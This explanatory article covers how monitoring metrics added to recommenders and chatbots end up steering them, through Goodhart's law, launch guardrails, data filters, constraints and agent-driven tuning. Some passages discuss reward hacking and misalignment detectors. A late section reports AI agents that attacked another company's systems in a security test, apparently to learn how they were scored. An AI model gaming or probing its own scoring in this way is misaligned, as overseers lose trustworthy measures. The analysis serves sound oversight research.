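# How added monitoring metrics change the behaviour of a deployed reward-optimising system

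## Rewards, oversight metrics and Goodhart's law

A reward-optimising system is software that chooses its actions to make some number as large as possible. Examples include a video app's recommender, which picks the next clip, and a chatbot that its developers tune on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Companies often add metrics after launch to watch for harms that the number leaves out. A video company, for instance, might start counting how often viewers report a clip. Even when these metrics are meant only for display on a dashboard, they often come to influence the software, sometimes for the better and sometimes in ways that improve the metric while the harm continues elsewhere. The general worry about using measures for control dates from the 1970s and is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

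### A video app that maximises watch time

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a simple hypothetical video app. A clip starts playing when a viewer opens the app. The viewer can swipe to skip it, and another clip plays automatically if the viewer reaches the end. The software chooses the next clip based only on what that viewer has watched and skipped before.

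The policy is the rule that turns this history into a choice. An engineer could write one by hand, for instance "play recent clips on the topic this viewer most often watches to the end". The obvious flaws of that policy are that people get bored of one topic and that the app never tests whether they would like others. Alternatively, an algorithm can find the policy by trial and error. The engineer then only has to supply a reward, which is the number that training maximises. Total watch time is the natural candidate. The algorithm tries clips, records how long people watch, and shifts the policy towards the choices that produced more watch time.

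Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies this set-up, writes the policy as $\pi$, a function that gives each possible next clip a probability in light of the viewing history. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ (say, the seconds a viewer spends on that clip), the algorithm looks for the $\pi$ with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps ahead that count, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, above 0 and at most 1, that shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a minute of watching ten clips from now counts for about as much as 21 seconds now. Nothing outside $r_t$ enters the sum, so a clip that someone watches for a minute and that leaves them miserable gets a reward of 60, the same as a clip they watch for a minute and love.

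Watch time is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can measure directly. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recount that Google, in a 2012 blog post, took more viewing on YouTube as a sign that viewers were happier with what they found. They also cite Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, who says that this choice favoured conspiracy videos, since a viewer who comes to believe that the rest of the media is lying stays on YouTube longer. This is one insider's explanation rather than an experimental result, but it is a plausible account of how watch time could rise without viewers being better served.

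Many recommenders do not use reinforcement learning. When Gilbert and colleagues wrote in 2022, the large social media platforms mostly relied on supervised learning, in which a model learns from past examples to predict some quantity, and on hand-written rules that turned the predictions into a feed. Such a system can still optimise something, even though its model is trained only to predict.

In this example with invented numbers, a video feed always plays the clip with the highest predicted watch time. On Monday, the model predicts that a certain group of viewers will spend 30 seconds on a cooking clip and 31 on an angry rant, so the feed plays the rant. These viewers actually watch it for 45 seconds. That night the engineers retrain the model on logs that include Monday, and on Tuesday the rant leads by about 15 seconds for everyone with a similar history. The cooking clip drops out of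 the feed. Each night's retraining moves the feed toward the policy with the most watch time, even though the system isn't explicitly programmed to find that policy, because the feed always plays the top prediction and the results are used to train the next model.

This is cruder optimisation than the formula above describes. If the model had underrated the cooking clip, the app would have stopped showing it and might never have corrected the mistake, whereas a good reinforcement learning algorithm uses some of its tries to explore. The retrained model also doesn't plan ahead. Gilbert and colleagues similarly argue that contextual bandits can exploit a flawed reward but cannot plan to manipulate a viewer over weeks. These algorithms learn which action earns the most reward in each situation but ignore how that action changes later situations.

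Engineers supply some of the missing foresight. They compare watch time on a new version of the app with watch time on the old one, and keep the version with more. The white paper calls this "human-driven RL", and it matters as much as anything inside the model. Training, selection among versions and hand-tuning all affect the feed by adding optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly a measure is pushed upwards.

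### Performance metrics and oversight metrics

Several of the same researchers developed the white paper's main proposal further in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023). They recommend that the people who deploy a system like the video app keep a document about it, called a Reward Report, and revise it as the system changes. Existing documentation mostly described a model at the moment of release, which is not much help with a feed that changes every night.

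In the part of the document on the system's purpose, the designers list two kinds of metric. Performance metrics are those in the reward, plus any others the designers use to tune the system. Oversight metrics are not in the reward but matter to whoever oversees the system. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a difference in performance between demographic groups. For each oversight metric, the designers must explain why it is not part of the reward and why someone must monitor it.

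Suppose the video company adds the number of viewer reports per thousand views as a monitoring metric. Reports can reveal a problem that the reward misses, because watch time can rise when clips upset people. The company may have several reasons to leave reports out of the reward. Reports are rare, so most clips have zero or one, which tells the training algorithm very little. Organised groups can flood the report button to bury a clip they dislike. Including reports would also require the company to decide how many minutes of viewing make up for one report, and it may not want to write that number down. Or it may simply want one measurement that the system is not trained to improve. The precautions needed later depend on the reason. The metric might well join the reward once there is more data if sparse data is the problem, but it should stay out if the company wants an independent measurement.

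Which of the two sorts a metric belongs to depends on people's habits as well as on the code. A number that is absent from the reward can still count as a performance metric if designers use it to tune the system. Classifying the reports-per-thousand figure therefore requires knowing what the staff do after reading it.

There are still good reasons to want such figures. The white paper argues that sound documentation needs rich measurements of behaviour that are not part of the reward, because these reveal reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. It also suggests that human designers who decide how to turn predictions into actions can lower that risk, especially if they keep monitoring after launch. Gilbert and colleagues also have designers specify in advance which readings would force a review. They support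 this with worked examples, including one for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with user feedback. Its candidate performance metrics included conversation length and the ratio of negative to positive feedback. The examples make the scheme look workable, but they are not evidence that teams who use it run safer systems.

### Three kinds of feedback

Both publications sort the ways in which a deployed system and its surroundings act on each other into control, behaviour and exogenous feedback.

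Control feedback is the quickest kind. The policy stays fixed, but its choices depend on what just happened. For example, if a viewer skips two football clips, the third clip is about something else. A household thermostat works the same way, switching the furnace on and off under a fixed rule.

In behaviour feedback, the rule itself changes in response to results. This happens when the video app is retrained each night, and when an engineer decides to ship the version with more watch time. A smart thermostat would do the same if it detected that it kept overshooting and adjusted how soon it turned the furnace on. Gilbert and colleagues observe that responsibility becomes unclear with this kind of feedback. If someone starts watching violent extremist clips and the app then supplies more and more of them, it is hard to say who chose that.

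Exogenous feedback is slower and reaches further, because the world around the system changes in response to what the system does. Creators notice which clips the app promotes and make more like them, including outrage or conspiracy clips if those hold attention. The next model then trains on a different supply of clips. Smart thermostats can change a whole town's electricity load once enough homes have them. A designer could in theory include these effects in the optimisation by using a longer horizon and richer observations, but Gilbert and colleagues doubt that this is possible in practice and regard some exogenous feedback as unavoidable. This is a problem for a company that monitors for harm, because much of the harm may come through exogenous feedback, which the reward and the model represent least well.

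### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply. Each chose the measure of money that had so far had the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. Britain had adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart described the experience as "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984, a reprint of a 1975 paper). By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust would have disturbed them anyway, but Goodhart later explained in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures the banks had targeted. That comparison is the best part of the evidence, because the shocks hit the other measures too.

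Goodhart stated this as a law at a conference in Sydney in 1975: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He has since called it a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Most people know it in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997, about the auditing of British universities, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

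The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea independently, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that he arguably did so first. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it become, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to track. One of his examples was Chicago, where vote counting had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any, yet people trusted the census figures and suspected the votes. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs and money had always depended on the votes, while politicians had made little use of the census until recently. He conceded that most of the evidence was anecdotal.

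People quote these sentences interchangeably, but they make different claims. Goodhart's concerns a relationship between two quantities, one that people can control and one they care about, and it allows for exceptions ("will tend to"). Strathern's concerns only the measure, and states without qualification that it is spoiled once it becomes a target. Neither mentions damage to the underlying activity, which is the second half of Campbell's law. Campbell's law also does not require a target. It applies whenever a measure is used in decisions, and the trouble grows with the amount of use. Campbell's version is therefore the one to worry about when a company insists that a metric is not a target. Manheim and Garrabrant, who distinguish four mechanisms under the name "Goodhart's law", remark that the term is now used so broadly that its meaning may be ambiguous.

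The severity of the collapse depends on the case, and Goodhart has helped to analyse one where it can be corrected. *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) describes a statistician who fits a scoring formula to honest data, publishes it, and applies it to people who can alter their own data with some effort or expense. Suppose the video app's formula awards $\beta$ points per unit of some feature of a clip, and faking $a$ units takes effort or expense equivalent to $ca^2/2$ points. The creator then does best by faking $a = \beta/c$ units, which makes every score $\beta^2/c$ too high. With $\beta = 2$ and $c = 4$, the creator fakes half a unit and the score rises by one point. If faking is easier, with $c = 1$, the score rises by four. A statistician who knows $c$ can subtract the excess and recover accurate predictions. The creators still waste effort on faking,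 because any one of them who stopped would fall behind. The correction works only if $c$ is known and is the same for everyone. Hennessy and Goodhart point to earlier work in which differences between people make the bias impossible to remove.

Goodhart's law applies directly to the reward. Training raises or lowers a measure, so, as Thomas and Uminsky put it, the measure is the target by definition. An oversight metric seems safe from this because it has no apparent way to affect the system. In the video app, the reward is watch time, and the policy takes the viewing history as its input. The number of reports per thousand views appears on a screen in the office. The ranking model never receives it, the nightly retraining job does not load it, and the creators cannot see it.

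In schools, metrics change behaviour because people respond to being measured. In a talk on educational assessment, Alison Wolf said that "people, unlike beams, do not simply lie there when they are being measured", least of all when the result affects their future. But a ranking model has no stake in the result and no information that anyone is counting reports. How, then, can a number that people only read on a screen change which clips the app plays?

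## How a metric meant for watching begins to steer the system

A metric usually changes which clips the system shows because people read it and respond. An engineer sees reports rise after a launch and reduces the weight of a signal that favours angry clips. A manager holds back the next version until reports fall. Companies also connect metrics to the system more directly, and most of these connections exert more optimisation pressure. The table lists common uses of a metric, roughly from the weakest pressure to the strongest.

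| Use of the metric | What goes in | Who or what selects | Optimisation pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard on which nobody acts | A chart | Nobody | None |
| Engineers tune weights after reading it | Readings before and after each change | Engineers, or an AI agent doing their job | Grows with the number of tries |
| Guardrail on launches | The difference between test groups | A rule, often with human review | Small per launch, but it accumulates |
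| Filter on training data | A score for each example | A threshold | Acts on every example at each retraining |
| Constraint | The metric's level compared with a floor | An algorithm that adjusts a weight | None above the floor, as much as it takes below |
| Term in the reward | A score for each action | The training algorithm | Acts at every training step |
| System able to find out how it is scored | Whatever the system learns about the scoring | The system itself, while running | Potentially the strongest, with no further training |

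The order is only rough, because a guardrail that a company applies to thousands of launches can shift a system further than a reward term with a tiny weight.

### Dashboards and the people who read them

A metric that nobody acts on has no effect on viewers' feeds. Goodhart's law therefore gives no reason to distrust the metric, but the metric doesn't protect anyone either. Acting on it once changes little. If reports double overnight and engineers find and fix a bug, they have used the metric as intended.

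Optimisation pressure on a metric builds when people routinely check it, adjust the system and check it again. A team that tries a new setting every week and keeps whichever gives the fewest reports has, after a year, picked the best of 52 settings. This optimises the system for fewer reports, as training would, but more slowly.

That slowness used to be a limit. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that manual work on a YouTube recommender allowed roughly one to ten experiments a week, compared with about 100 when AI agents proposed changes, wrote the code and ran the tests.

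Meta has automated the routine of reading metrics and adjusting the system. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that reads a recommender's operating metrics every three days, compares them with a record of its last three rounds, and changes the live settings. On a video service, the agent controlled how many candidate clips each of several sources could contribute. Its first proposal raised watch time slightly. The second shifted too much between sources and had no measurable effect. A later proposal raised viewing sessions by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15%. Nobody retrained the language model between rounds, so the improvement came entirely from repeatedly reading the metrics and adjusting the settings.

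On a second service, the agent's job was to cut serving costs, and engagement became the metric to watch. The first round saved millions of dollars a year. The second round increased those savings by 44% while leaving engagement "statistically unchanged". If that is the condition for going ahead, a change can still reduce engagement by an amount too small for the test to detect.

### Launch gates

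Many companies write such conditions down as guardrail metrics. These are oversight metrics that can block or delay a change if they worsen in an A/B test. In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) sets out the theory behind Spotify's launch recommendations. At least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, must improve. Every guardrail metric, such as podcast minutes, must pass a non-inferiority test, which rules out a loss bigger than a margin the company chose beforehand. The test must reject $\delta \le -\epsilon$, where $\delta$ is the change in the metric and $\epsilon$ is the margin. Further tests check for significant deterioration in any metric and for faults in the experiment itself.

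When every guardrail must pass, each added guardrail makes a harmless change more likely to be rejected. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore have experimenters plan for more statistical power as they add guardrails, which in practice means larger tests.

According to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), Airbnb's system flagged about 25 experiments a month for people to review, and the teams concerned stopped about five of them. One of its guardrails flags any estimated fall in a metric larger than a threshold $t$, and another requires the test to run until the standard error is below a fraction of $t$, for example $0.8t$. With a standard error of $0.8t$, a true fall of exactly $t$ would go unflagged half the time, and a change with no effect would still be flagged about one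 time in ten, so the flags need review.

A launch gate is itself an optimiser, because each new version builds only on the changes that passed. Suppose that changes to the video app alter reports per thousand views at random, with an average effect of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5%. Suppose also that the company measures these effects perfectly and blocks every change that raises reports by more than 0.5%. About 84% of changes pass, and they lower reports by 0.14% on average. After 200 launches, reports are about 25% lower, although no engineer tried to lower them. The gate has worked well if the surviving changes upset fewer people, but it would also pass changes that merely made the report button harder to find.

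Even so, a gate pushes much less than training on the same measure would, because it only picks among candidates that developers built for other reasons. The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues this for tests that try to detect whether an AI model has aims its developers did not intend. If someone asks passers-by to translate a phrase into French, the first to manage it probably speaks French. But if a poster first offers £1,000,000 to anyone who can say "I want a million pounds" in French, the next passer-by can look the sentence up, and winning is no longer evidence of speaking the language. Training on a measure is like putting up the poster, because the system can learn whatever passes the test.

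The post also considers the objection that using a test to select models achieves little when good models are rare and the test is poor. If 1% of models have the intended aims and those models are twice as likely to pass as the rest, only about 2% of the models that pass have the intended aims.

The contrast weakens once rejected candidates shape the next ones. AgentX is a set of AI agents that run recommender experiments at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. *AgentX* (2026), a report by the team that built it, describes three weeks in which the system produced 374 ideas, of which 106 passed review, 100 reached a live test, and 10 did well enough to launch fully. In the main feed, the launches raised total time spent in the app by a combined 0.561%.

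After each test, an evaluation agent returns a verdict of keep, extend or discard. Each part of the business has its own guardrails, and a combined score weighs several goals against each other, so one falling metric does not automatically stop a change. Severe deterioration blocks the launch, while moderate deterioration sends the change to an exception review, where it can still go ahead if the gain is large enough. Some metrics are only for observation and cannot block anything.

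The team argues for exceptions because rigid vetoes on noisy metrics would reject good changes, and the arithmetic for five guardrails supports this. But exceptions also let a change breach a guardrail if it brings enough benefit elsewhere, so how much protection remains depends on how often reviewers approve them.

AgentX also keeps a memory of failures. If a boost for infrequent users worsened a retention guardrail metric, the system marks that combination as high-risk so that its agents can avoid it when they next propose ideas. The guardrail then affects which changes are proposed as well as which are kept. There is little sign that this effect was large in the first three weeks, when weak hypotheses, guardrail risks and expected null results together accounted for 1.2% of the ideas rejected before coding. Another 65% were rejected because another experiment already held the setting they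 needed.

YouTube gives its agents a looser form of guardrail. The prompt for the agent that chooses candidates for live testing includes an instruction to keep a certain metric from rising more than 1%. Human engineers also review the measurements at the end, but the instruction itself doesn't guarantee that the agent's choices will stay within the limit.

### Losses too small for any one test

Take a guardrail with a margin of 0.5%, and a test just large enough that a harmless change passes 80% of the time. A change that truly lowers the outcome by 0.1% passes about 63% of the time. The gate stops some of these changes, then, but if the company keeps proposing them, most get through. None of those that pass shows a statistically significant loss. After 200 such launches, the outcome stands at

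$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$$

of its original level, a fall of about 18%. AgentX's ten launchable results in three weeks would add up to 200 in a little over a year.

The example assumes that every change moves the outcome in the same direction. If each were equally likely to raise or lower it by 0.1%, the changes would mostly cancel, and the typical total after 200 launches would be only about 1.4% in either direction. Small losses accumulate when they share a cause. In the video app, that cause could be the reward. If slightly more provocative clips hold attention slightly longer, each launch that increases watch time may add a few more of them.

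Whether a company can detect a 0.1% loss depends on the metric and the traffic. Wang and colleagues report site-wide metrics with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.02 to 0.05 percentage points either way, which is precise enough. Changes in rare events are much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1% change in reports, each group would need about 16 million reports, even if every report were independent of the others. At one report per thousand views, that is 16 billion views per group. Harm metrics often count rare events, so a company may be least able to detect small changes in the harms it most needs to prevent.

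Combining metrics can help detect real effects. Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues (2024), in *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them*, examined hundreds of past experiments at the Indian video platforms ShareChat and Moj. They counted an experiment as a success if daily users, users who engaged with something, or time spent improved, and they corrected for running several tests. This method missed 35% fewer real effects than using daily users alone, or could reach the same sensitivity with a sample 3.5 times smaller. They first checked that none of the three metrics had ever moved significantly in the wrong direction when the outcome was known. A company that has just added a harm metric has no past results to use for this check.

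It can instead compare the combined effect of all 200 launches against a holdout group, which is a set of users it keeps on an old version for a long time. An 18% difference is far easier to detect than 200 differences of 0.1%. The comparison may also reveal losses that develop after a short test ends.

### Filters on training data

A filter uses the metric to decide which examples a model learns from. The video company might delete every view that ended in a report before the nightly retraining. In a system that predicts watch time, this can lead the feed to promote videos that people report. Suppose 100 people see an angry rant. Ninety watch it for 45 seconds, and ten report it after 5. The average is 41 seconds, so the feed ranks it below a cooking clip that averages 43. Deleting the ten reported views raises the rant's average to 45. The feed now ranks the rant first, because the filter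 removed the short views of the people who disliked it.

Filtering makes more sense when the model learns by imitation. A chatbot developer might have a classifier score the chatbot's answers, discard the bad ones, and train the chatbot to imitate the rest. If 10% of answers are bad and the filter catches half of them at random, the bad share of the training data falls to about 5%. Repeating the cycle on the new chatbot's answers cuts that share to under 3%, assuming perfect imitation. The filter steadily pushes the chatbot towards whatever passes, even though the chatbot never receives a score. Kinds of bad answers that the classifier always misses stay in the data.

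### Constraints, prices and fixed weights

A company may prefer to state what it will not give up and let an algorithm do the adjusting. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected reward under policy $\pi$, and let $M(\pi)$ be the value of an added metric for which higher is better, such as a satisfaction score from a viewer survey. The company wants the most reward it can get while the score stays above a floor $m$:

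$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(\pi) \ge m$$

The standard way to handle such a problem is to combine the two parts into one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) + \lambda\,\bigl(M(\pi) - m\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

At the solution, the multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward lost per unit when the floor is raised slightly. If the policy clears the floor with room to spare, $\lambda$ is zero and the metric does not steer the policy.

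Suppose $x$ is the share of the feed that goes to provocative clips, average watch time is $60 + 20x - 10x^2$ minutes a day, and the survey score is $80 - 10x$. Maximising watch time alone gives $x = 1$, with 70 minutes and a score of 70. Requiring a score of at least 75 lowers $x$ to 0.5 and watch time to 67.5 minutes. At that point, raising the score by one more point reduces watch time by about one minute, so $\lambda = 1$. The company would get the same policy by adding the survey score to the reward with a fixed weight of 1.

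When the system changes, a fixed weight lets the satisfaction score move, while a floor keeps the score from falling below a set level by adjusting the weight it implies. Suppose a new model gets better at picking provocative clips, so that watch time becomes $60 + 26x - 10x^2$. With the fixed weight, the best policy moves to $x = 0.8$ and the score drops to 72. With the floor, $x$ stays at 0.5 and the implied weight rises to 1.6. If viewers instead tire of provocation, watch time might become $60 + 8x - 10x^2$. Watch time alone would then favour $x = 0.4$, where the score of 76 is above the floor, so the implied weight falls to zero. The fixed weight still rewards satisfaction as much as before, which moves the best policy to $x = 0$.

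An algorithm can find the price by repeated correction:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(m - \hat{M})\bigr)$$

Here $\hat{M}$ is the latest measured score and $\eta$ is a step size. The weight on the metric rises when the score is below the floor and falls when it is above. Engineers who raise a weight whenever the dashboard looks bad are roughly following this rule by hand.

The rule is also dangerous because it keeps raising the weight on the survey score. If surveying happier users is the only way to improve the score without losing much reward, the weight will keep rising until the system does so. A fixed weight would at least limit how much reward the system gives up for a better score.

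YouTube uses an automatic method of this general kind. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe a system that adjusts the weights in a ranking formula so that several secondary metrics stay above their floors. In a small fraction of requests, it shows viewers randomly chosen clips in prominent positions and records what they do. For any proposed weights, the software works out which clip in each random pair the formula would rank higher, and averages the metric over these winners. It then searches for the smallest weights that clear every floor:

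$$\min_{W} \lVert W \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad S_i(W) \ge \epsilon_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

$S_i$ is a secondary metric, $\epsilon_i$ is its floor, and $W = 0$ leaves the original ranking unchanged. The software repeats the search regularly, for instance every day. The search differs slightly from the Lagrangian problem because it minimises the change to the ranking as a proxy for the loss of reward. In both, a metric already above its floor gets a weight of zero.

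To test ACT, Chang and colleagues altered a model in a way they knew would lower a certain property of the recommended videos. In live experiments, the property fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight set by hand and by 2.25% with ACT. ACT removed about five-sixths of the drop, but the remainder was almost three times the 0.8% shift that a routine retraining typically causes. A second metric, concerning the ranking of different video formats, changed by 0.39% with the fixed weight and by 0.03% with ACT, which was too small to distinguish from zero in the test. The 0.39% change was a rise, although the variant was meant to produce a fall. These results show that ACT can hold a metric near its target. They don't include how much the correction lowered the primary metric, which a company would want to know.

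The remaining 2.25% may come from the estimate, because ACT targets a score calculated from the random pairs rather than the live metric. Across 100 past A/B tests, the score and the live metric had a correlation of 0.82, which leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. CORAL can guarantee that its agent never exceeds a serving budget, because software can calculate whether a configuration fits the budget before applying it. No one can calculate harm to viewers in advance in the same way, so the reliability of a limit on harm depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

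ACT applies the same floors to every experimental version, which makes comparisons between versions fairer but also makes the metric less useful as a warning. If a new model favours worse clips, ACT raises the weight and the metric barely moves. The change shows up in the weight instead, so someone should monitor it.

### When users affect one another

Estimates get worse when a change for one group affects another. Suppose a ride-hailing company pays drivers extra to work in one zone. Trips there rise from 100 to 110, and trips in the zone next door fall from 100 to 94 because drivers have left it. Comparing the two zones suggests a gain of 16 trips. The true gain across both zones is 4, because the second zone's loss is counted as part of the first zone's gain when the second zone is used as the baseline.

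Kim, Byun and Jang (2026), in *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, studied this problem in a simulation built from 3.1 million New York City trips. The simulated company chooses which of 232 zones get driver incentives, aiming to maximise total trips while limiting how many trips 46 underserved zones may lose. It has six months of data from half-hour slots in which it assigned incentives at random. The demand and waiting times are real, but Kim and colleagues chose the effects of the incentives.

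The random slots rarely contain the exact situation that a plan would create, such as an untreated zone with four of its six neighbours treated. Direct estimates existed for only 17 to 19% of candidate plans. Borrowing data from similar situations fills the gaps but adds an error that ordinary confidence intervals do not account for. The company is also more likely to choose a plan whose harm it has underestimated, because such a plan is more likely to look both safe and profitable.

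Kim and colleagues compared two rules in a scenario where only the underserved zones lose trips to their neighbours. A rule that treated the estimates as accurate chose an unsafe plan in 16% of its selections. Their rule, which subtracts a bound on the borrowing error as well as the usual statistical margin, chose an unsafe plan in 2 of 3,571 selections, or 0.06%. The safer rule kept the status quo in about a quarter of runs, compared with under 2% for the simpler one, and on average it gained 43% fewer extra trips. More data reduces these drawbacks, and with two years of slots the safer rule kept the status quo only 4% of the time.

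In another scenario, every zone could lose trips to its neighbours. The simple rule then chose unsafe plans less than 1% of the time, because plans that hurt underserved zones tended to reduce total trips as well. The careful guardrail matters most when plans that increase the reward also cause harm.

Even the careful rule depends on a correct model of who affects whom. It assumes that only immediate neighbours matter, in proportion to how many of them receive incentives. When the simulated losses followed actual trip flows instead, 56% of its selections were unsafe. In some cases with hidden spillovers, longer experiments led to more unsafe choices, probably because extra data narrows the statistical margin around an estimate that is still wrong.

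### Metrics inside the reward, and systems that look for the scoring

When a metric becomes part of the reward, the training algorithm itself selects for behaviour that improves the metric. The video company could subtract 600 from the reward for every report, so that one report cancels ten minutes of viewing. Every training step would then push the policy away from clips that draw reports, and the algorithm would exploit any pattern in the report data, including those nobody has noticed. Chatbot developers can likewise subtract a monitor's penalty from the reward.

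A metric can also enter the reward without anyone planning it. One of the YouTube agents described by Wang and colleagues rewrites the reward. It searches user logs for signals that predict desirable behaviour, drawing on about a hundred signals and combinations, including watch time, survey answers and retention. It then trains models on new definitions of the reward. One definition, which added a signal of whether the user was actively engaging with content, raised the main metric for that part of YouTube by 0.17%.

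The agent is doing what its developers asked. But if a company had put a survey in those logs as an independent check, such an agent might find that the answers predict retention and add them to the reward. Keeping a metric separate then requires controlling what the agent can read, as well as a decision by the designers to leave the metric out of the reward.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post about misalignment detectors, warns against treating the measures used for training and those used for checking as naturally separate. Ordinary training objectives already contain many partial proxies for good behaviour. Developers have to choose which of these to train on and which to keep for checking, and that choice determines what they can still measure.

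Even if developers keep a metric out of the reward and the launch rules, a system may still adapt to it while running if training has taught it to pursue good scores and it can find out how it is scored by inspecting files, logs or the scoring program. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents which attacked another company's systems during a security test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked. The ranking model in the video app cannot investigate its scoring, because it only takes in viewing histories and returns predictions.

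## How a metric's score rises without the improvement it stands for

A ranking model can improve on an added metric without making viewers better off, even if it has no information about how it is scored. Suppose the video company keeps adjusting the feed to reduce reports per thousand views, hoping that fewer reports mean fewer upset viewers. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a metric can improve without an improvement in what it stands for.

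### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The regressional variant comes from measurement error. Anyone who selects for an inexact metric also selects for its error. The setting that scores best out of 52 weekly settings, for instance, does so partly because it is good and partly because it ran in a lucky week, when few people pressed the report button. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as the most fundamental because it affects every inexact metric.

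The extremal variant appears when optimisation pushes a metric outside the range in which people studied it. For example, reports may have varied between one and three per thousand views, with viewers happier in the weeks with fewer. Getting the rate down to 0.1 might take a feed so bland that people leave it playing in the background and report nothing because they aren't watching. The company may have assumed that the relationship between reports and happiness was a straight line when it was a curve. Or a different process may take over beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

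In the causal variant, the company's own change breaks the link between metric and goal. Hiding the report button is plain gaming, since it improves the score without improving what the metric is meant to measure. But a real improvement can weaken a metric too. Videos that stall put people in a bad mood, so they enjoy the app less and report more. If engineers fix the stalling, reports fall and enjoyment rises. Because stalling was part of the reason reports tracked enjoyment, the remaining differences in reports are a poorer guide for the next change.

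The adversarial variant involves other people with their own aims, such as groups that file mass reports or publishers who adapt to a platform's metrics. Manheim and Garrabrant also place the "cobra effect" here. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

### When half the gain is noise

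The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. Take a metric for which higher is better, such as the average score in a viewer survey. Let $G$ be a new version's true effect on satisfaction and $\xi$ the survey's error, so that the measured effect is

$$M = G + \xi$$

Assume that $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The expected true effect of a version that measured $m$ is then

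$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\xi)}\, m$$

With equal variances, the fraction is one half. This also follows from symmetry, because if $G$ and $\xi$ have the same distribution, each accounts for half of $m$ on average.

Suppose the company tests 100 versions, and both $G$ and $\xi$ have a standard deviation of one point. The highest measured effect will be about 3.5 points, but that version's true improvement will be about 1.8. A second survey with new viewers would reveal the shortfall if the error came from who happened to answer, but it would show 3.5 again if the survey has a lasting bias, say towards clips that make people feel clever.

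Still, 1.8 points is a good result. A company that could observe $G$ directly and pick the best version would gain 2.5, so choosing by the noisy survey achieves 71% of the possible gain. In this model, choosing from more versions never lowers the expected true gain, which rises to 2.7 with 10,000 versions.

### Heavy tails

That last result depends on the error being normally distributed, which makes extreme values very rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied how $M$ and $G$ correlate among only the top values of $M$ under different error distributions. For normal error, the correlation shrinks towards zero very slowly and stays positive. For exponential error and a goal with an upper limit, $G$ eventually stops improving, so further selection is useless but harmless.

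Selection does damage when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. A clip's share count might behave like this. Shares usually reflect enjoyment, but occasionally a clip gets a million because it promises a prize draw.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang take a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error whose probability density falls off as $x^{-\beta}$. Among options that clear a high threshold $m$, those with true value $g$ have an average score of

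$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid M \ge m,\ G = g] = m + \frac{m - g}{\beta - 2}$$

An option worth $g$ needs an error of at least $m - g$ to clear the threshold $m$. With this kind of error, the expected overshoot is proportional to the error required, so worse options that clear the threshold overshoot it further on average. With $\beta = 3.5$ and $m = 10$, worthless options that clear the threshold have an average score of 16.7, and the best ones have an average score of 16.0. Among options that clear the threshold, a higher score is therefore evidence of a lower true value. As $m$ rises, the average of $G$ among these options first rises and then falls back to what it would be without selection.

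Selecting only the highest scores can be risky even when the metric and the goal are highly correlated overall. In this heavy-tailed setting, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selecting less than the top 49% is risky at a correlation of 0.9, and that at 0.99 the threshold is the top 14%. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, however, the correlation among the top values approaches 1, because the most extreme scores then mostly belong to extremely good options.

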